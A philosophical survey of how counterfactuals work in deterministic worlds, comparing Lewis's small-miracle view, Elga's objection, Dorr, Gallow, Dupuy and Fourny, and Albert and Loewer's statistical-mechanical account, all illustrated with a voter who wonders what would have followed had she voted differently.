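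Dorr's domino example is a reason not to accept this absurd result and conclude that counterfactuals break down in deterministic worlds. If we know how the dominoes are arranged, we can work out which ones would have fallen if somebody had pushed the third, whether or not strict laws govern them. Closure also seems to hold here, since its known exceptions involve either impossible suppositions, such as "if I were a poached egg", or infinitely many premises, and the voter's case has neither. So most philosophers say that either the past or the laws would have been different if the voter had decided differently.

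### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, holds the past fixed. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday. We may briefly reason that Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked Jack for help today, there would have to have been no quarrel. Lewis calls this backtracking. He thinks it is acceptable in a special context, but that we soon go back to assuming the quarrel happened whatever Jim does today. The voter was backtracking when she thought that if she had voted for Archer, he would have to have run a better campaign.

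Lewis's simplest method for evaluating the ordinary kind of counterfactual is to keep history exactly as it was until shortly before the act, make the smallest change that allows the act, and apply the actual laws from then on. The change needs a short transition period. If a match is lying a foot from the matchbox and we suppose that someone strikes it at noon, we should allow time for the match to reach the box.

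But the recipe assumes a fixed past without explaining it. It also rules out time travel in advance, and it doesn't cover suppositions that aren't about a particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". Lewis wanted the fixed past to follow from something more general. He had already proposed that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the worlds most similar to ours where its supposition is true.

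In *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, Bennett (1984) describes an objection to this that he and Kit Fine found independently. Suppose that in 1972 Nixon had a button that would have started a nuclear war. A world where he presses it and the current happens to die in the wire is much more like ours than one devastated by nuclear war. It seems to follow that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been no war.

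Lewis answered by specifying which similarities count, in order of importance.

1. Avoid large miracles, which break the actual laws in many different ways.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as big as possible.
3. Avoid small miracles, which break the laws in only a few places.
4. Prefer approximate similarity in other matters, though Lewis doubted whether this should count at all.

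Four worlds compete to be the closest one in which Nixon presses the button.

| What happens | Large miracle? | Exact match with our history | Small miracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past differs, the laws hold, war follows | No | At no time | 0 |
| A few neurons misfire in Nixon's head, war follows | No | Until just before he presses | 1 |
| The same, but the current dies in the wire | No | Until just before he presses | 2 |
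| The same, but every trace of the press vanishes | Yes | Always, except for a few seconds | 1 |

We can rule out the last world because it contains a large miracle, the world with a different past because it never matches ours exactly, and the world where the current dies because it contains one more small miracle than necessary. That leaves the world where a few neurons misfire and war follows, which is the answer we wanted.

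Putting the world back on its actual course would take more than stopping the current. By then the wire has warmed up, dust has moved, and light reflected from Nixon's thumb is on its way to the moon. Undoing all of that would require many different breaches of law. So Lewis thinks a small miracle can split a world off from ours but only a large one can bring the two back together, which is why his ranking favours keeping the past.

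On Lewis's view, the world a century before the election was exactly as it actually was. The voter's brain was also the same a minute before she voted, assuming the transition takes less than a minute. She was still annoyed and still meant to vote for Boyd. Then a few of her neurons broke the laws of nature and she voted for Archer. People don't normally change their minds this way, but Lewis can reply that we care about what the act leads to and rarely about how it came about.

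### An egg that was never cracked

Bennett noticed that a small miracle can sometimes make two worlds converge, but he couldn't show that this happens with the actual world. Adam Elga shows that it does in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001), where he argues that Lewis's ranking fails to keep the past fixed in many ordinary cases.

In Elga's example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at eight o'clock, and by five past it is cooked. In reverse, the egg uncooks itself, gathers into a ball and leaps up into its shell. The laws of physics allow this, but only if the molecules' movements are extraordinarily well coordinated. If we disturbed even a few of them, the egg would almost certainly stay in the pan.

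We can use this to build a different past.

1. Take the exact state of the world at 8:05, with the cooked egg in the pan.
2. Shift a few molecules slightly.
3. Run the laws backwards from there to get everything before 8:05.
4. Keep everything after 8:05 exactly as it actually was.

In this world the egg never leaps back into its shell when we run time backwards, so Gretta never cracked it. It has always been in the pan, and anybody who remembers her cracking it has a false memory. The only breach of the laws is the slight shift at 8:05.

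This world contains no large miracle and matches ours exactly for the whole future. The world Lewis wants matches ours for the whole past and also needs a small miracle, so his ranking gives no reason to prefer it. If the universe had a beginning but will have no end, Elga's world matches ours for longer. The ranking therefore can't rule out that the past would have been wildly different if Gretta hadn't cracked the egg.

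We can do the same with the voter if we suppose only that she didn't vote for Boyd. That night, her ballot is in the box with a mark for Boyd that nobody made, though she remembers making it. The mark was already there a minute before the time when she actually voted. The disturbance spreads backwards in time, so a century earlier it has reached far beyond her town, and the world of 1900 may look nothing like ours.

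Elga's objection defeats the ranking but not the small miracle. Lewis could return to his simple recipe and stipulate that the past stays fixed. The philosopher Barry Loewer offers a different repair based on statistical mechanics.

### How late the change can come

In 1984 Bennett doubted that we need miracles at all. Some world is in exactly the same state as Lewis's world at the moment Nixon presses the button, but obeys the actual laws at all times. It has the same future as Lewis's world, including the war, and differs only in its past, so it serves just as well for working out what pressing the button leads to. The current can't die in the wire there either, because that would break a law. Lewis had to distinguish large miracles from small ones only because he gave so much weight to exact match with the actual world.

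But Elga's egg gives us reason to expect the same kind of bizarre history that Gretta's kitchen had if we change a few neurons at the moment of the act and run the laws backwards. Someone who wants to keep the laws does better to make a tiny change in the distant past and run the laws forwards.

Bennett later reconsidered his ban on miracles. In his 2003 book, *A Philosophical Guide to Conditionals*, he describes the imagined world as following ours until a fork, which should come as late as possible without requiring anything extravagant. The fork can be caused by a small miracle or by an "exploding difference", a discrepancy that was always there but too small to notice until it suddenly grew. So people who disagree about whether the past or the laws give way can still agree about when the imagined world visibly departs from ours.

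Putting the fork as late as possible sometimes gives strange results. In one of Dorr's examples, a bomb goes off in a flimsy building and the building collapses. Preventing the collapse but not the explosion would mean moving the bomb or shoring up the walls, which takes time and so needs an earlier fork, whereas preventing the explosion takes only a small miracle just beforehand. Always choosing the latest fork therefore implies that if the building hadn't collapsed, the bomb wouldn't have gone off.

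Dorr also imagines Fred telling Mary over the phone that if he were there, he would give her a hug. If history diverged from its actual course as late as possible, a freak gust of wind might carry Fred across town, but then he would arrive too shaken to hug her. It is more natural to suppose that he set out earlier in the ordinary way.

The latest possible fork for the voter is a twitch of the hand that accidentally puts her mark next to Archer's name. If she wants to know what would have happened had she meant to vote for him, the fork has to come early enough for her to change her mind. If that takes several minutes, her brain would already have been noticeably different a minute before the vote. The world a century earlier would have looked the same whether or not a miracle caused the fork, but it would have been exactly the same only if one did.

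### A past that differs very slightly

Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ all the way back. He agrees with Lewis that we rely on history when we reason about counterfactuals. For example, whether "If John had forgotten breakfast today, it would have been the first time in months" is true depends on whether John ate breakfast on the other days. But it doesn't depend on the position of every molecule in his toast, so an approximate match with the actual past is enough.

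Lewis had doubted that two deterministic worlds could stay only slightly different for long, because small differences tend to grow. Dorr answers with a fact about our best deterministic theories, which is that they are continuous. Let $F(x, p)$ be the state that the laws produce after time $x$ from a starting state $p$, and let $d$ measure how different two states are. Then for any length of time $t$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, every starting state $p'$ close enough to $p$ satisfies

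$$d\big(F(x, p'), F(x, p)\big) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } t.$$

So a world that starts close enough to the actual world will stay as close to it as we like for as long as we like.

The growth of small differences, which worried Lewis, helps Dorr because it lets worlds that have been almost identical for billions of years separate within seconds. Suppose, as a toy example, that differences grow tenfold every second. If two worlds differ by one millimetre when the voter picks up her pencil, they differed by $10^{-60}$ millimetres a minute earlier. A century earlier, the difference in millimetres had about three billion zeros after the decimal point.

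This shows that nearly identical pasts can lead to different futures, but not that one of them leads to a vote for Archer. Dorr thinks one very likely does. Scientists successfully model neuron firing as a chance process, and in deterministic models of such processes, tiny differences in starting conditions usually decide the outcome. He therefore expects nearly identical pasts to be able to lead to any medically possible pattern of firing within a few seconds.

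His main argument against miracles is about Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. Frank is debating Nancy, who insists that the law has exceptions, and nobody has put a glass of water on his lectern. If we hold the past exactly fixed, a glass of water there would have required a breach of the law. It follows that if someone had given Frank some water, his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake, which seems plainly false.

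It would also free Frank from regret. Whatever foolish thing he did, he could tell himself that his life's work would have been wrong if he hadn't done it. If he followed causal decision theory (CDT) and cared most about his career, he would prefer whichever act he most expected to perform, since any other would require a miracle. Suppose he buys ten lottery tickets every time he leaves the house. By CDT, he should buy them again because he expects to. If Frank convinced Nancy, she would have the opposite problem. She would wish that she had been right, so she would always prefer the act she least expected to perform and could never settle on one. Arif Ahmed has restated the same difficulty as explicit bets.

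A defender of miracles could try to tell a similar story about the past. Dorr imagines Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the early universe, together with the laws, guaranteed that there would be no glass on this particular lectern. On Dorr's own view, she would have been wrong if there had been a glass of water there. But this isn't very strange, because she chose to devote her career to a claim about the glass. Frank's law is simple enough for someone to spend a career on, whereas a description of the early universe that settles where a glass will be is far too long for anyone to think.

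This argument depends on the laws being simple and the past complicated. Dorr accepts that if the past were simple and the laws complicated, we should keep the past and give up the laws. If the universe had begun perfectly mirror-symmetric and the laws preserved the symmetry, he would keep both facts, because both are simple. He accepts the surprising consequence that if you had raised your arm, your mirror twin would have raised hers, although neither of you affects the other. This resembles the dilemma against an exact copy, but the voter's 3,000 fellow protesters aren't mirror images of her, so this case doesn't settle how they would have voted.

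Keeping the laws creates problems in other cases. Suppose the president and everyone in line to replace him were in Washington yesterday. It then seems true that if a large comet had hit the city, the country would have had no president. But no comet was nearby, so under the actual laws, a comet that hit the city would have had to be on a different course for weeks or even years. Astronomers would probably have seen it, and the government would have evacuated. Dorr has two options, neither very comfortable. He can call the original claim false, or he can keep the history of the Earth fixed separately, which means supposing that odd air currents or lapses of attention kept every astronomer from noticing the comet.

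The other drawback of Dorr's view is that it makes the distant past depend on what we do now. Dorr replies that Lewis's transition period already makes the recent past depend on the present, and nobody takes that to be backward causation. He adds that the dependence on his view involves only microscopic facts, where our ordinary ideas about causes are least reliable. This is a reasonable defence, but some easily described facts about the past still depend on what we do. "The world in 1900 was such that, given the laws, she would vote for Boyd" is true, and on Dorr's view it would have been false if she had voted for Archer.

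On his account, nobody could have seen the difference in 1900. Her brain would also have looked the same a minute before the vote, unless we put the fork earlier to give her time to think. But the vote for Archer would have had ordinary causes, and no law would have failed.

### Asking about the past and the laws separately

Gallow gives up closure, an option Dorr thought unpromising. He is interested in causal counterfactuals, which hold fixed whatever the supposed act does not causally influence. The voter's choice influences neither the world in 1900 nor whether the laws hold. So if she had voted for Archer, 1900 would have been the same, and no law would have failed.

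His method is surgery on a causal model. One model has variables for her vote and for whether the world in 1900 was in its actual state. No arrow runs from the vote to the 1900 variable, so changing the vote doesn't change the state of the world in 1900. A second model replaces the 1900 variable with one for whether a miracle occurs, and changing the vote doesn't produce a miracle.

We can't combine the two models, because Gallow requires the variables in a model to be distinct, which means at least that every combination of their values is possible. But a vote for Archer is impossible if 1900 is the same and no miracle occurs. So no correct model contains all three variables, and his theory gives no answer when we ask whether the past *and* the laws would both have stayed the same.

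There is an independent reason for the rule. Suppose a die lands on five, which is both high and odd. If a model treated "high" and "odd" as separate variables, we could change one by surgery and leave the other alone. We would then have to say either that if the die hadn't landed high, it would still have landed odd, or that if it hadn't landed odd, it would still have landed high, and neither seems true.

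Gallow also has to show that the vote doesn't influence miracles. In a deterministic model, one thing influences another only if the second varies with the first in a fixed way across all nearby worlds. Suppose, as Lewis thinks, that nearby worlds differ from ours through small miracles. In the actual world, the voter chooses Boyd without a miracle. In other nearby worlds, she also votes for Boyd but presses a little harder on the pencil, which requires a miracle. The same vote occurs with and without a miracle, so it doesn't determine whether there is one. If nearby worlds differ through small changes in the past instead, the same argument shows that the vote doesn't determine the past.

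This works only if slightly different versions of what actually happened count as nearby worlds. Gallow argues that they should, using the example of the Defenestration of Prague, when Protestants threw Catholic officials out of a window in 1618. Without Jesus there would have been no Catholic Church and no defenestration. But his birth didn't guarantee it, because history could have gone very differently if he had been born in a slightly different way. We would miss this if we considered only the birth exactly as it happened.

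By the same rule, the voter's brain would have been exactly the same a minute before the vote, and so would the world a century earlier, since her vote doesn't influence its own past. She can make each of these claims, and also say that no law would have failed, but there is no possible world in which they are all true and she votes for Archer. That matters a great deal if she wants to picture a complete world in which she voted differently, though it may not if she only wants to know what her vote would have caused.

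Gallow isn't sure that the voter lacks control over the past and the laws taken together, even though she controls neither separately. He compares a coin that you could have tossed but didn't. You can't control whether it lands heads or whether it lands tails, but you can control whether it lands at all, since you can leave it in your pocket. So control over a combination doesn't require control over either part. The example doesn't show that the voter has such control, because tossing a coin is an ordinary way to make it land, and we have no comparable account of how voting would change the past or break a law.

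### Letting predictions change with the choice

Dorr allows the past to vary only in ways nobody would notice, while the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny allow noticeable differences. Fourny (2018), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, credits Dupuy with separating causal dependence from counterfactual dependence. A prediction made yesterday can't be an effect of today's choice, but it can still be true that if the choice had been different, the prediction would have been too.

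Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, distinguishes two meanings of "free". A choice is independently free if everything outside its causal reach would have been the same whatever the agent chose. For every option $A_i$ and every claim $Q$ about things outside that reach,

$$Q \iff (A_i > Q).$$

A choice is contingently free if, for each option, there is a possible world, perhaps with a different past, in which the agent takes it. We can then also assume that a predictor would have been right whatever the agent did, so that $A_i >$ "the predictor expected $A_i$".

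In Newcomb's problem, an independently free agent holds the prediction fixed and takes both boxes. A contingently free agent reasons that if she had taken both, the opaque box would have been empty, so she takes only the opaque box. Fourny still weights outcomes by the probabilities of counterfactuals, as CDT does, so the same formula can lead to either choice, depending on which kind of freedom the agent is assumed to have.

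Fourny's other example is a baker, Peter, who can give Mary a loaf before she pays. If he keeps the loaf, both get 0. If he hands it over and she pays, both get 1, but if she doesn't pay, he gets −1 and she gets 2. Standard game theory predicts that Mary would keep her money once she had the bread, and that Peter, knowing this, wouldn't give it to her.

Fourny and Dupuy suppose instead that Peter predicts Mary perfectly. If she weren't going to pay, he would have known and kept the loaf, so there is no consistent history in which she takes the bread without paying. She pays, and both do better than under the standard prediction. Dupuy conjectured that this kind of reasoning always leads to exactly one outcome, and that no other outcome is better for every player. Fourny and colleagues proved this for games in which players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between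 outcomes.

But Mary is already holding the loaf, so she knows that Peter gave it to her, and he can't take back that decision. If she supposes that he didn't, she is no longer supposing that she keeps her money after receiving the bread, which is the option she is considering. Fourny replies that she is ruling out an inconsistent history, but this requires Peter to be right in every possible world, and real bakers are sometimes wrong. He also points out that many people pay when nobody would punish them for not paying. That is weak evidence for his theory, because they may pay out of habit or fairness, or because they want bread tomorrow.

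In the 2018 paper, Fourny argues that correlation has no direction in time, so if the present is correlated with the past, the past is correlated with the present. That is true, but it doesn't establish counterfactual dependence. Smoking can be correlated with a gene even if a smoker who abstained would still have had the same genes. Fourny's 2019 paper separates the two more carefully. There he assumes that the prediction is perfectly accurate and doesn't try to derive this from the correlation.

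On that assumption, if the voter had chosen Archer, her brain a minute earlier would have been in a state that led to that choice in the ordinary way, and visible facts about the past might have differed too. Suppose that in the 1920s someone with perfect foresight wrote down that she would vote for Boyd and locked the paper in a bank vault. Dupuy and Fourny hold that if she had voted for Archer, the paper would have had Archer's name on it. Lewis would say that it would still have had Boyd's name on it and the prediction would have been wrong.

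## Hold the visible state of the world fixed and vary the fine detail of the brain

Barry Loewer, building on work by the philosopher of physics David Albert, uses statistical mechanics to reach a view much like Dorr's, in which the laws hold and the past differs only in its fine detail. In *Counterfactuals and the second law*, Loewer holds the macrostate of the world fixed at the moment of the decision, lets the microstate vary, and works out how probable various outcomes are.

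The laws of motion alone are not enough for this, because they allow pasts that make our records false, such as one in which the egg was never cracked. Albert and Loewer make such pasts extremely improbable by adding a claim about how the universe began and a claim about probability.

### Why the laws of motion are not enough

An ice cube in a pail of warm water melts, and nobody has ever seen one form there. This is an instance of the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system almost never decreases. The laws of motion alone don't explain it, because they allow every process to run in reverse.

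The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained it by counting microstates. The entropy of a macrostate depends on how many microstates share it. Strictly, there are infinitely many, so physicists instead measure the volume they take up in the space of all possible microstates. By this measure, nearly all the microstates of a half-melted ice cube lead to more melting.

Nearly all the microstates compatible with a half-melted ice cube lead to more melting, but nearly all of them also evolved from a state in which more of the ice had melted. If every one of these microstates is equally probable, then half an hour ago the pail almost certainly held lukewarm water, and the cube formed by itself. The same reasoning applies to every other record. In Loewer's example, a photograph of Bill Clinton would more probably have formed by chance from scattered molecules than from somebody taking his picture. Anyone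 who believed this would have no reason to trust the records of the experiments that support the physics.

Albert and Loewer's solution, which they call the Mentaculus, has three parts.

1. The dynamical laws, $L$, which they usually assume to be deterministic.
2. The Past Hypothesis, $PH$. The universe began in a particular macrostate with very low entropy.
3. A uniform probability distribution over all the microstates compatible with that starting macrostate.

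Together these give a probability for any claim about the world, given any other:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{\text{volume of starting microstates that lead to both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{volume of starting microstates that lead to } A}$$

Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, points out that the uniform distribution now applies to the beginning of the universe and not to the present. This removes the false pasts, because among the histories that begin in the low-entropy state and contain a half-melted ice cube today, hardly any contain one that formed by itself.

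The Past Hypothesis also helps explain why we have records of the past but not of the future. When we see a footprint on a beach and infer that someone walked there, we assume that the sand was damp and soft beforehand. Albert calls this earlier state a "ready condition", and he thinks the low-entropy beginning plays the same role for the universe. No comparable condition constrains the universe's final state. So, at least where there are records, the visible state of the world today usually fits only one visible past but many visible futures. It may leave a good chance of rain tomorrow and a good chance of none, even if the exact microstate already determines which will happen.

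Loewer counts the Past Hypothesis and the probability distribution as laws. He follows Lewis's view that the laws belong to whichever true system best combines simplicity with informativeness, and he thinks these two add a lot of information for very little extra complexity. Hemmo and Shenker, in *Is the Mentaculus the Best System of Our World?*, think they need not be separate laws, because we can infer both from the laws of motion and what we observe. Loewer also concedes that nobody has yet shown that every objective probability comes from this one distribution, but its probabilities for ordinary events look right. *Mentaculus Laws and Metaphysics* (2019) describes the possible worlds in which somebody rolls a die. On plausible assumptions, the die lands on an odd number in half of these worlds and on five in a sixth of them, and almost all of them had lower entropy before the roll. The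 voter needs probabilities of this kind, which give sensible chances for what comes next and a past that agrees with her memories.

### Loewer's rule for decisions

Loewer treats a decision as an event in a small region of the brain. The event is too small to show up in the brain's macrostate but large enough to have a positive probability, and it is correlated with what the body does next. A decision is "open" to someone if it is compatible with the macrostate of her brain. Loewer supposes that all the open decisions are equally likely given the macrostate of the world. He also supposes that she directly controls which decision she makes, though he allows that this may be a fiction.

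Let $M(t)$ be the macrostate of the whole world at time $t$, including her brain, and let $D(t)$ be a decision she makes then. Loewer's rule is that

"If I were to decide $D$ at $t$, the probability of $B$ would be $x$" is true if $P(B \mid M(t) \land D(t)) = x$.

If someone decides to bet that a fair coin will land heads, her probability of winning is a half, because the visible state of the world doesn't determine how the coin will land. For a past decision, we use the visible state at that time. For example, we can take the visible state just before Oswald fired at Kennedy, add a last-moment decision not to fire, and conclude that Kennedy would probably have served out his term.

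Unlike Lewis's theory, this rule doesn't require us to rank worlds by similarity. Lewis's theory also requires the consequent to hold in all the closest worlds, and Heitmann objects that this would make almost every ordinary counterfactual false. One example is the claim that if I had put my hot tea in the freezer, it would have been colder a minute later. However close to the actual world we look, there are a few microstates in which heat flows from the freezer into the tea. Their total probability is negligible, so they make almost no difference under Loewer's rule. But the rule covers only claims about what the probability of something would have been, and people rarely express their regrets that way.

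The philosopher Paul Horwich asked why anyone should care about counterfactuals that obey Lewis's elaborate ranking. Loewer has a good answer for his own counterfactuals, which is that people whose expectations match these probabilities are more likely to get what they want. They don't need to know any statistical mechanics. Someone who knows that the air is above freezing can predict that the new snow will melt, because most of the rest of the world's macrostate is irrelevant.

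The rule also avoids the mismatch between ballot and lamp in the polling booth, as long as the scanner reads the voter's brain just after she decides.

### A brain with 1,000 microstates

Suppose the voter is standing in the booth with her pencil over the paper. The visible state of the world includes the forecast, her wet coat, the leaflets in her kitchen and whatever traces of her grievance show up in the macrostate of her brain. An enormous number of microstates fit this, but let's pretend there are only 1,000, all equally probable and evolved from the low-entropy beginning. They differ only in the fine detail of her brain at this moment. She decides for Boyd in 500 of them and for Archer in the other 500.

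We want to know whether she will lie awake that night wondering about her vote. We run the laws forward from each microstate and count. Say that she lies awake in 300 of the Boyd cases and 100 of the Archer cases. Then

$$P(\text{awake} \mid M \land \text{Boyd}) = \frac{300}{500} = 0.6, \qquad P(\text{awake} \mid M \land \text{Archer}) = \frac{100}{500} = 0.2.$$

So if she decided for Archer, the probability that she would lie awake would be 0.2. The overall probability of a sleepless night is 0.4, but she doesn't need that number to compare the two votes.

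If we run the same 1,000 microstates backwards, every one leads to a week in which Archer's leaflets arrived on Monday, because the leaflets are in her kitchen and histories in which leaflets assemble themselves are too rare to appear among the 1,000. But each microstate has a different past, even if those pasts differed in 1900 only in the positions of a few molecules.

| | She decides for Boyd | She decides for Archer |
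|---|---|---|
| Number of microstates | 500 | 500 |
| Probability that she lies awake | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the leaflets came on Monday | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that 1900 was exactly as it actually was | 0.002 | 0 |

She actually voted for Boyd, so the actual microstate is one of the 500 Boyd microstates. None of the 500 Archer microstates leads back to the actual state of 1900. If she had decided for Archer, the fine detail of 1900 would certainly have been different, but everything on record about that year would have been the same.

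Even when the decision we suppose is the one she made, the rule averages over all the microstates that would have looked the same, rather than keeping the actual one. That is why the figure is 0.002, which looks odd given that she did decide for Boyd and 1900 was exactly as it was.

The example also shows why it does little harm to assume that open decisions are equally likely, though Loewer says in a note that this assumption is "certainly false". Suppose 900 of the microstates lead to Boyd and 100 to Archer, and she lies awake in 540 of the first group and 20 of the second. The two probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.2, because we work out each one within its own group, so the sizes of the groups don't matter as long as neither is empty.

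### Going back to when the vote was still open

On election night the voter may be asking about her ballot rather than a decision at a particular moment. Loewer extends the rule to acts by going back to the last moment when the decision to act was still open. For example, to judge whether there would have been a nuclear war if Nixon had pressed the button, we start from the macrostate at the last moment when he could still have decided to press it. We then ask how probable a nuclear war is, given that macrostate and given that he decided to press the button and did.

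For events that aren't acts, such as a forest fire starting at noon, Loewer goes back to the latest time at which an event about as probable as a decision could have started the fire. This restriction excludes freak fluctuations a moment before noon. But the fire might have started in several ways. For example, a camper may have dropped a lit cigarette a few minutes earlier that almost caught. Some of these fires would destroy the houses and others wouldn't, so Loewer suggests averaging over the possibilities, though he admits that the account is incomplete.

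Heitmann finds a further problem with going back to the latest time at which the supposed event was likely enough. If the event really happened, that may be the very moment at which it happened. If it didn't, we have to go further back. So when we compare "if she had voted for Archer" with "if she had voted for Boyd", we may be starting from two different times, and part of the difference between the answers may come from that. He proposes a single "branch-point time" for both, the closest time at which each alternative had more than a negligible probability. If $A$ is the event and $t^*$ is its branch-point time, then

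$$\text{if } A \text{ had happened, the probability of } B \text{ would be } P(B \mid A \land M(t^*)).$$

This is clearly better for the voter, because she wants to compare two votes rather than two starting points. It can also put the branch-point well before she reached the booth. If the leaflets had annoyed her so much that by Tuesday an Archer vote was no longer possible, we have to go back to Monday, before she read them. We then hold fixed the visible state of the world on Monday, and anything after that can differ, including how other people reacted to the same leaflets.

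The philosopher Alison Fernandes thinks people use counterfactuals both to reason about evidence and to reason about what someone can control, and that we should keep the two apart. *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* justifies going back to a branch-point by the first use, where counterfactuals help us reason about a situation in which the supposed event is as unsettled as possible. A voter who was torn on Sunday evening and nearly decided in the booth would go back to Sunday to reason about evidence. To reason about what she can control, she would do better to start from the booth, since by then she can no longer affect what happened on Monday.

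### Events that left no trace

Loewer holds only the present macrostate fixed, so the past stays the same only as far as the present contains records of it. The philosopher Douglas Kutach asks us to suppose that Atlantis existed and vanished without leaving a macroscopic trace. Almost none of the microstates compatible with the present macrostate have an Atlantis in their past. It seems to follow that if someone had lifted her left hand instead of her right, Atlantis would probably never have existed.

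Loewer accepts this and calls it strange but "not really unsettling". We can see why by adding Atlantis to the voter's example. Say that 10 of the 1,000 microstates have an Atlantis in their past, five in each group, and that the actual microstate is one of the ten. If she decided for Archer, the probability that Atlantis existed would be 0.01. But it would also be 0.01 if she decided for Boyd, so her vote can't make Atlantis more or less likely.

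This is a good answer for someone deciding what to do. It is less satisfying on election night, when she wants to know what the world would have been like, because it still implies that a real city would probably not have been there. We could avoid this by holding fixed the whole visible history up to the decision instead of only the present macrostate. But then we would be stipulating the difference between past and future that Loewer wants to explain.

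Albert's version has more trouble with the case because it gives yes-or-no answers. *Backward Causation* (Stradis 2022) describes it this way: among the possible microstates in which the act doesn't happen, we take the one closest to the actual microstate, run the laws from there, and see whether the other event still happens. One event causes another if both actually happened and the second wouldn't have happened without the first. In this case Atlantis did exist and probably wouldn't have in the closest alternative, so keeping your fingers still today probably causes it to have existed. Albert replies that we could never discover such a case, because we would need evidence of Atlantis and there isn't any.

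Stradis sees a worse problem with small events. Cities usually leave ruins, but many small past events seem to have left nothing. If a carp splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty and no trace remains, then on Albert's account you probably cause that splash by keeping your fingers still. There would be a vast number of such cases, even if nobody could identify one.

To save the account, Stradis argues that records disperse without vanishing. The splash makes waves, the waves startle a dragonfly, and a frog eats the dragonfly. A well-fed frog is very weak evidence of a carp, but the number of such traces grows over time. If each one raises the odds of the splash by one per cent, a thousand independent traces multiply the odds by $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000.

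This works only if the traces are independent and still macroscopic, and I doubt either is true for long. The frog's dinner and the surprise of a fisherman who saw the dragonfly both depend on the same dragonfly, so they aren't independent evidence. Most of the energy of the splash soon becomes heat. The information may survive in the exact motions of the water molecules, but neither Albert nor Loewer holds those fixed. So Stradis may be right about many events in the recent past, but I find it harder to believe that the present macrostate still settles whether a particular carp splashed over a thousand years ago.

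### Control over the microscopic past

The exact state of the world in 1900 depends on how the voter decides, since no Archer microstate has the same past as a Boyd one. Loewer denies that this lets anyone control the past. He says you can control whether something is so only if your deciding that it be so is correlated with its being so, and you know, or have reason to believe, that the correlation exists. He thinks it immensely implausible that any past microstate meets even the first condition.

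For example, suppose a particular molecule in Paris in 1900 was moving left in half of the 500 Archer pasts and half of the 500 Boyd pasts. The voter can't affect which way it was moving by choosing a candidate, and even if the numbers had differed slightly, she couldn't have known that they did. She also can't pick out one of the 500 Archer pasts by deciding, because she can't control which of the 500 Archer microstates her brain is in.

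But one fact about 1900 does meet both conditions: whether the world was then in a state that leads to a vote for Archer. As on Dorr's view, this fact depends on how she decides, and she can know that it does just by knowing that the laws are deterministic. Loewer might reply that we can describe those states only by the vote they lead to, so controlling this fact is just controlling her vote. That seems right for most purposes, but someone could still offer her a bet on whether the world was in such a state in 1900.

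The philosopher Mathias Frisch looks for control over something more ordinary. In his example, as Stradis reports it, a pianist plays a piece in which the same melody comes twice, followed by a different ending each time. She can't remember whether she has played the melody once or twice. She knows that she always plays the piece correctly, so whichever ending she plays is good evidence of how many times she has played the melody. Assuming there is no other record, she would probably have played the melody twice if she had played the second ending instead of the first. Because she knows about this correlation, by Loewer's definition she seems to control what she did a minute ago.

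Albert responds that control also requires her to be able to profit from it. Fernandes designed a case to meet this condition too. A fly is buzzing around a room, and a scientist will pay you if it passed your face a moment ago. You are an expert swatter who swats only when a fly has just passed. The only other record is a picture on a screen, which the scientist will check to decide whether to pay. If you swat, the fly was almost certainly there and you get the money. Fernandes argues that if you hadn't swatted, the picture would have been different as well.

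Stradis doubts that such cases leave so few records. If the pianist reliably plays the right ending, something in her brain must have kept count, even if she can't consciously recall the count. Her playing has also sent sound out of the window and moved air around the room. If we hold all this fixed and suppose that she plays the second ending after playing the melody once, we are supposing that she makes a mistake. The fly, too, will have left traces other than the picture on the screen.

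This is convincing for real pianos and flies, but it depends heavily on where we draw the line between a brain's macrostate and its fine detail. If the pianist's hidden count is part of the macrostate, it stays fixed and she could play the other ending only by mistake. If the count is too fine to be part of the macrostate and there is no other record of it, her decision is evidence about the past and Frisch's objection stands. Albert draws the line in a slightly unusual place. In a passage that Hemmo and Shenker quote, he holds fixed the macrostate of the world plus any microscopic features of a person's own brain that she can directly introspect, which wouldn't include a count she can't recall.

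Kutach (2010), in *The Asymmetry of Influence*, agrees that trying to meddle with the past is futile, but he thinks it is too simple to say this is because nothing can influence the past. For example, the microscopic past varies with the decision of Loewer's voter, but she still can't make use of this in any ordinary way.

### Who decides what counts as visible?

The philosopher Christian List uses the difference between levels of description to argue that people can act otherwise even if physics is deterministic. He distinguishes what is physically possible for someone from what is "agentially" possible. A voter's exact physical state may allow only one future. But we explain what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions, and many physical states can realize the same combination of these. If some of those states lead to a vote for Boyd and others to a vote for Archer, both votes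 are possible for her at the level of description we use for choices.

The 1,000 microstates fit this description well, but List and Loewer would sometimes disagree about which decisions are open. Two people can have the same beliefs and desires while one is much more tired, and her tiredness may show up in her brain's macrostate. If every microstate compatible with that macrostate leads to a vote for Boyd, voting for Archer isn't open to her in Loewer's sense. It could still be possible for her in List's sense, since other people with the same beliefs and desires would vote for Archer. List's account also doesn't by itself provide the probabilities she needs to work out what would follow from each vote.

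A natural objection is that the other options only seem possible because we have omitted the details that rule them out. *No Easy Compatibilism* criticizes List's argument along with two other recent attempts to reconcile free will with determinism. List can answer that we also omit microscopic detail when we say that a coin could have landed heads, and nobody thinks we should stop saying that. But almost anything counts as possible if we describe the situation coarsely enough. If we describe the voter only as an adult with a pencil, it is also possible for her to eat the ballot. So List has to justify preferring one level of description, and he does so on the grounds that our best explanations of human behaviour use it.

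In *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, Loewer (2020) applies his statistical account of counterfactuals to free will. According to the Consequence Argument, determinism would make our acts consequences of the laws and the distant past, neither of which is up to us, so our acts wouldn't be either. Loewer thinks Lewis's reply to this argument was on the right track but relied on a defective theory of counterfactuals, and he replaces that theory with his own.

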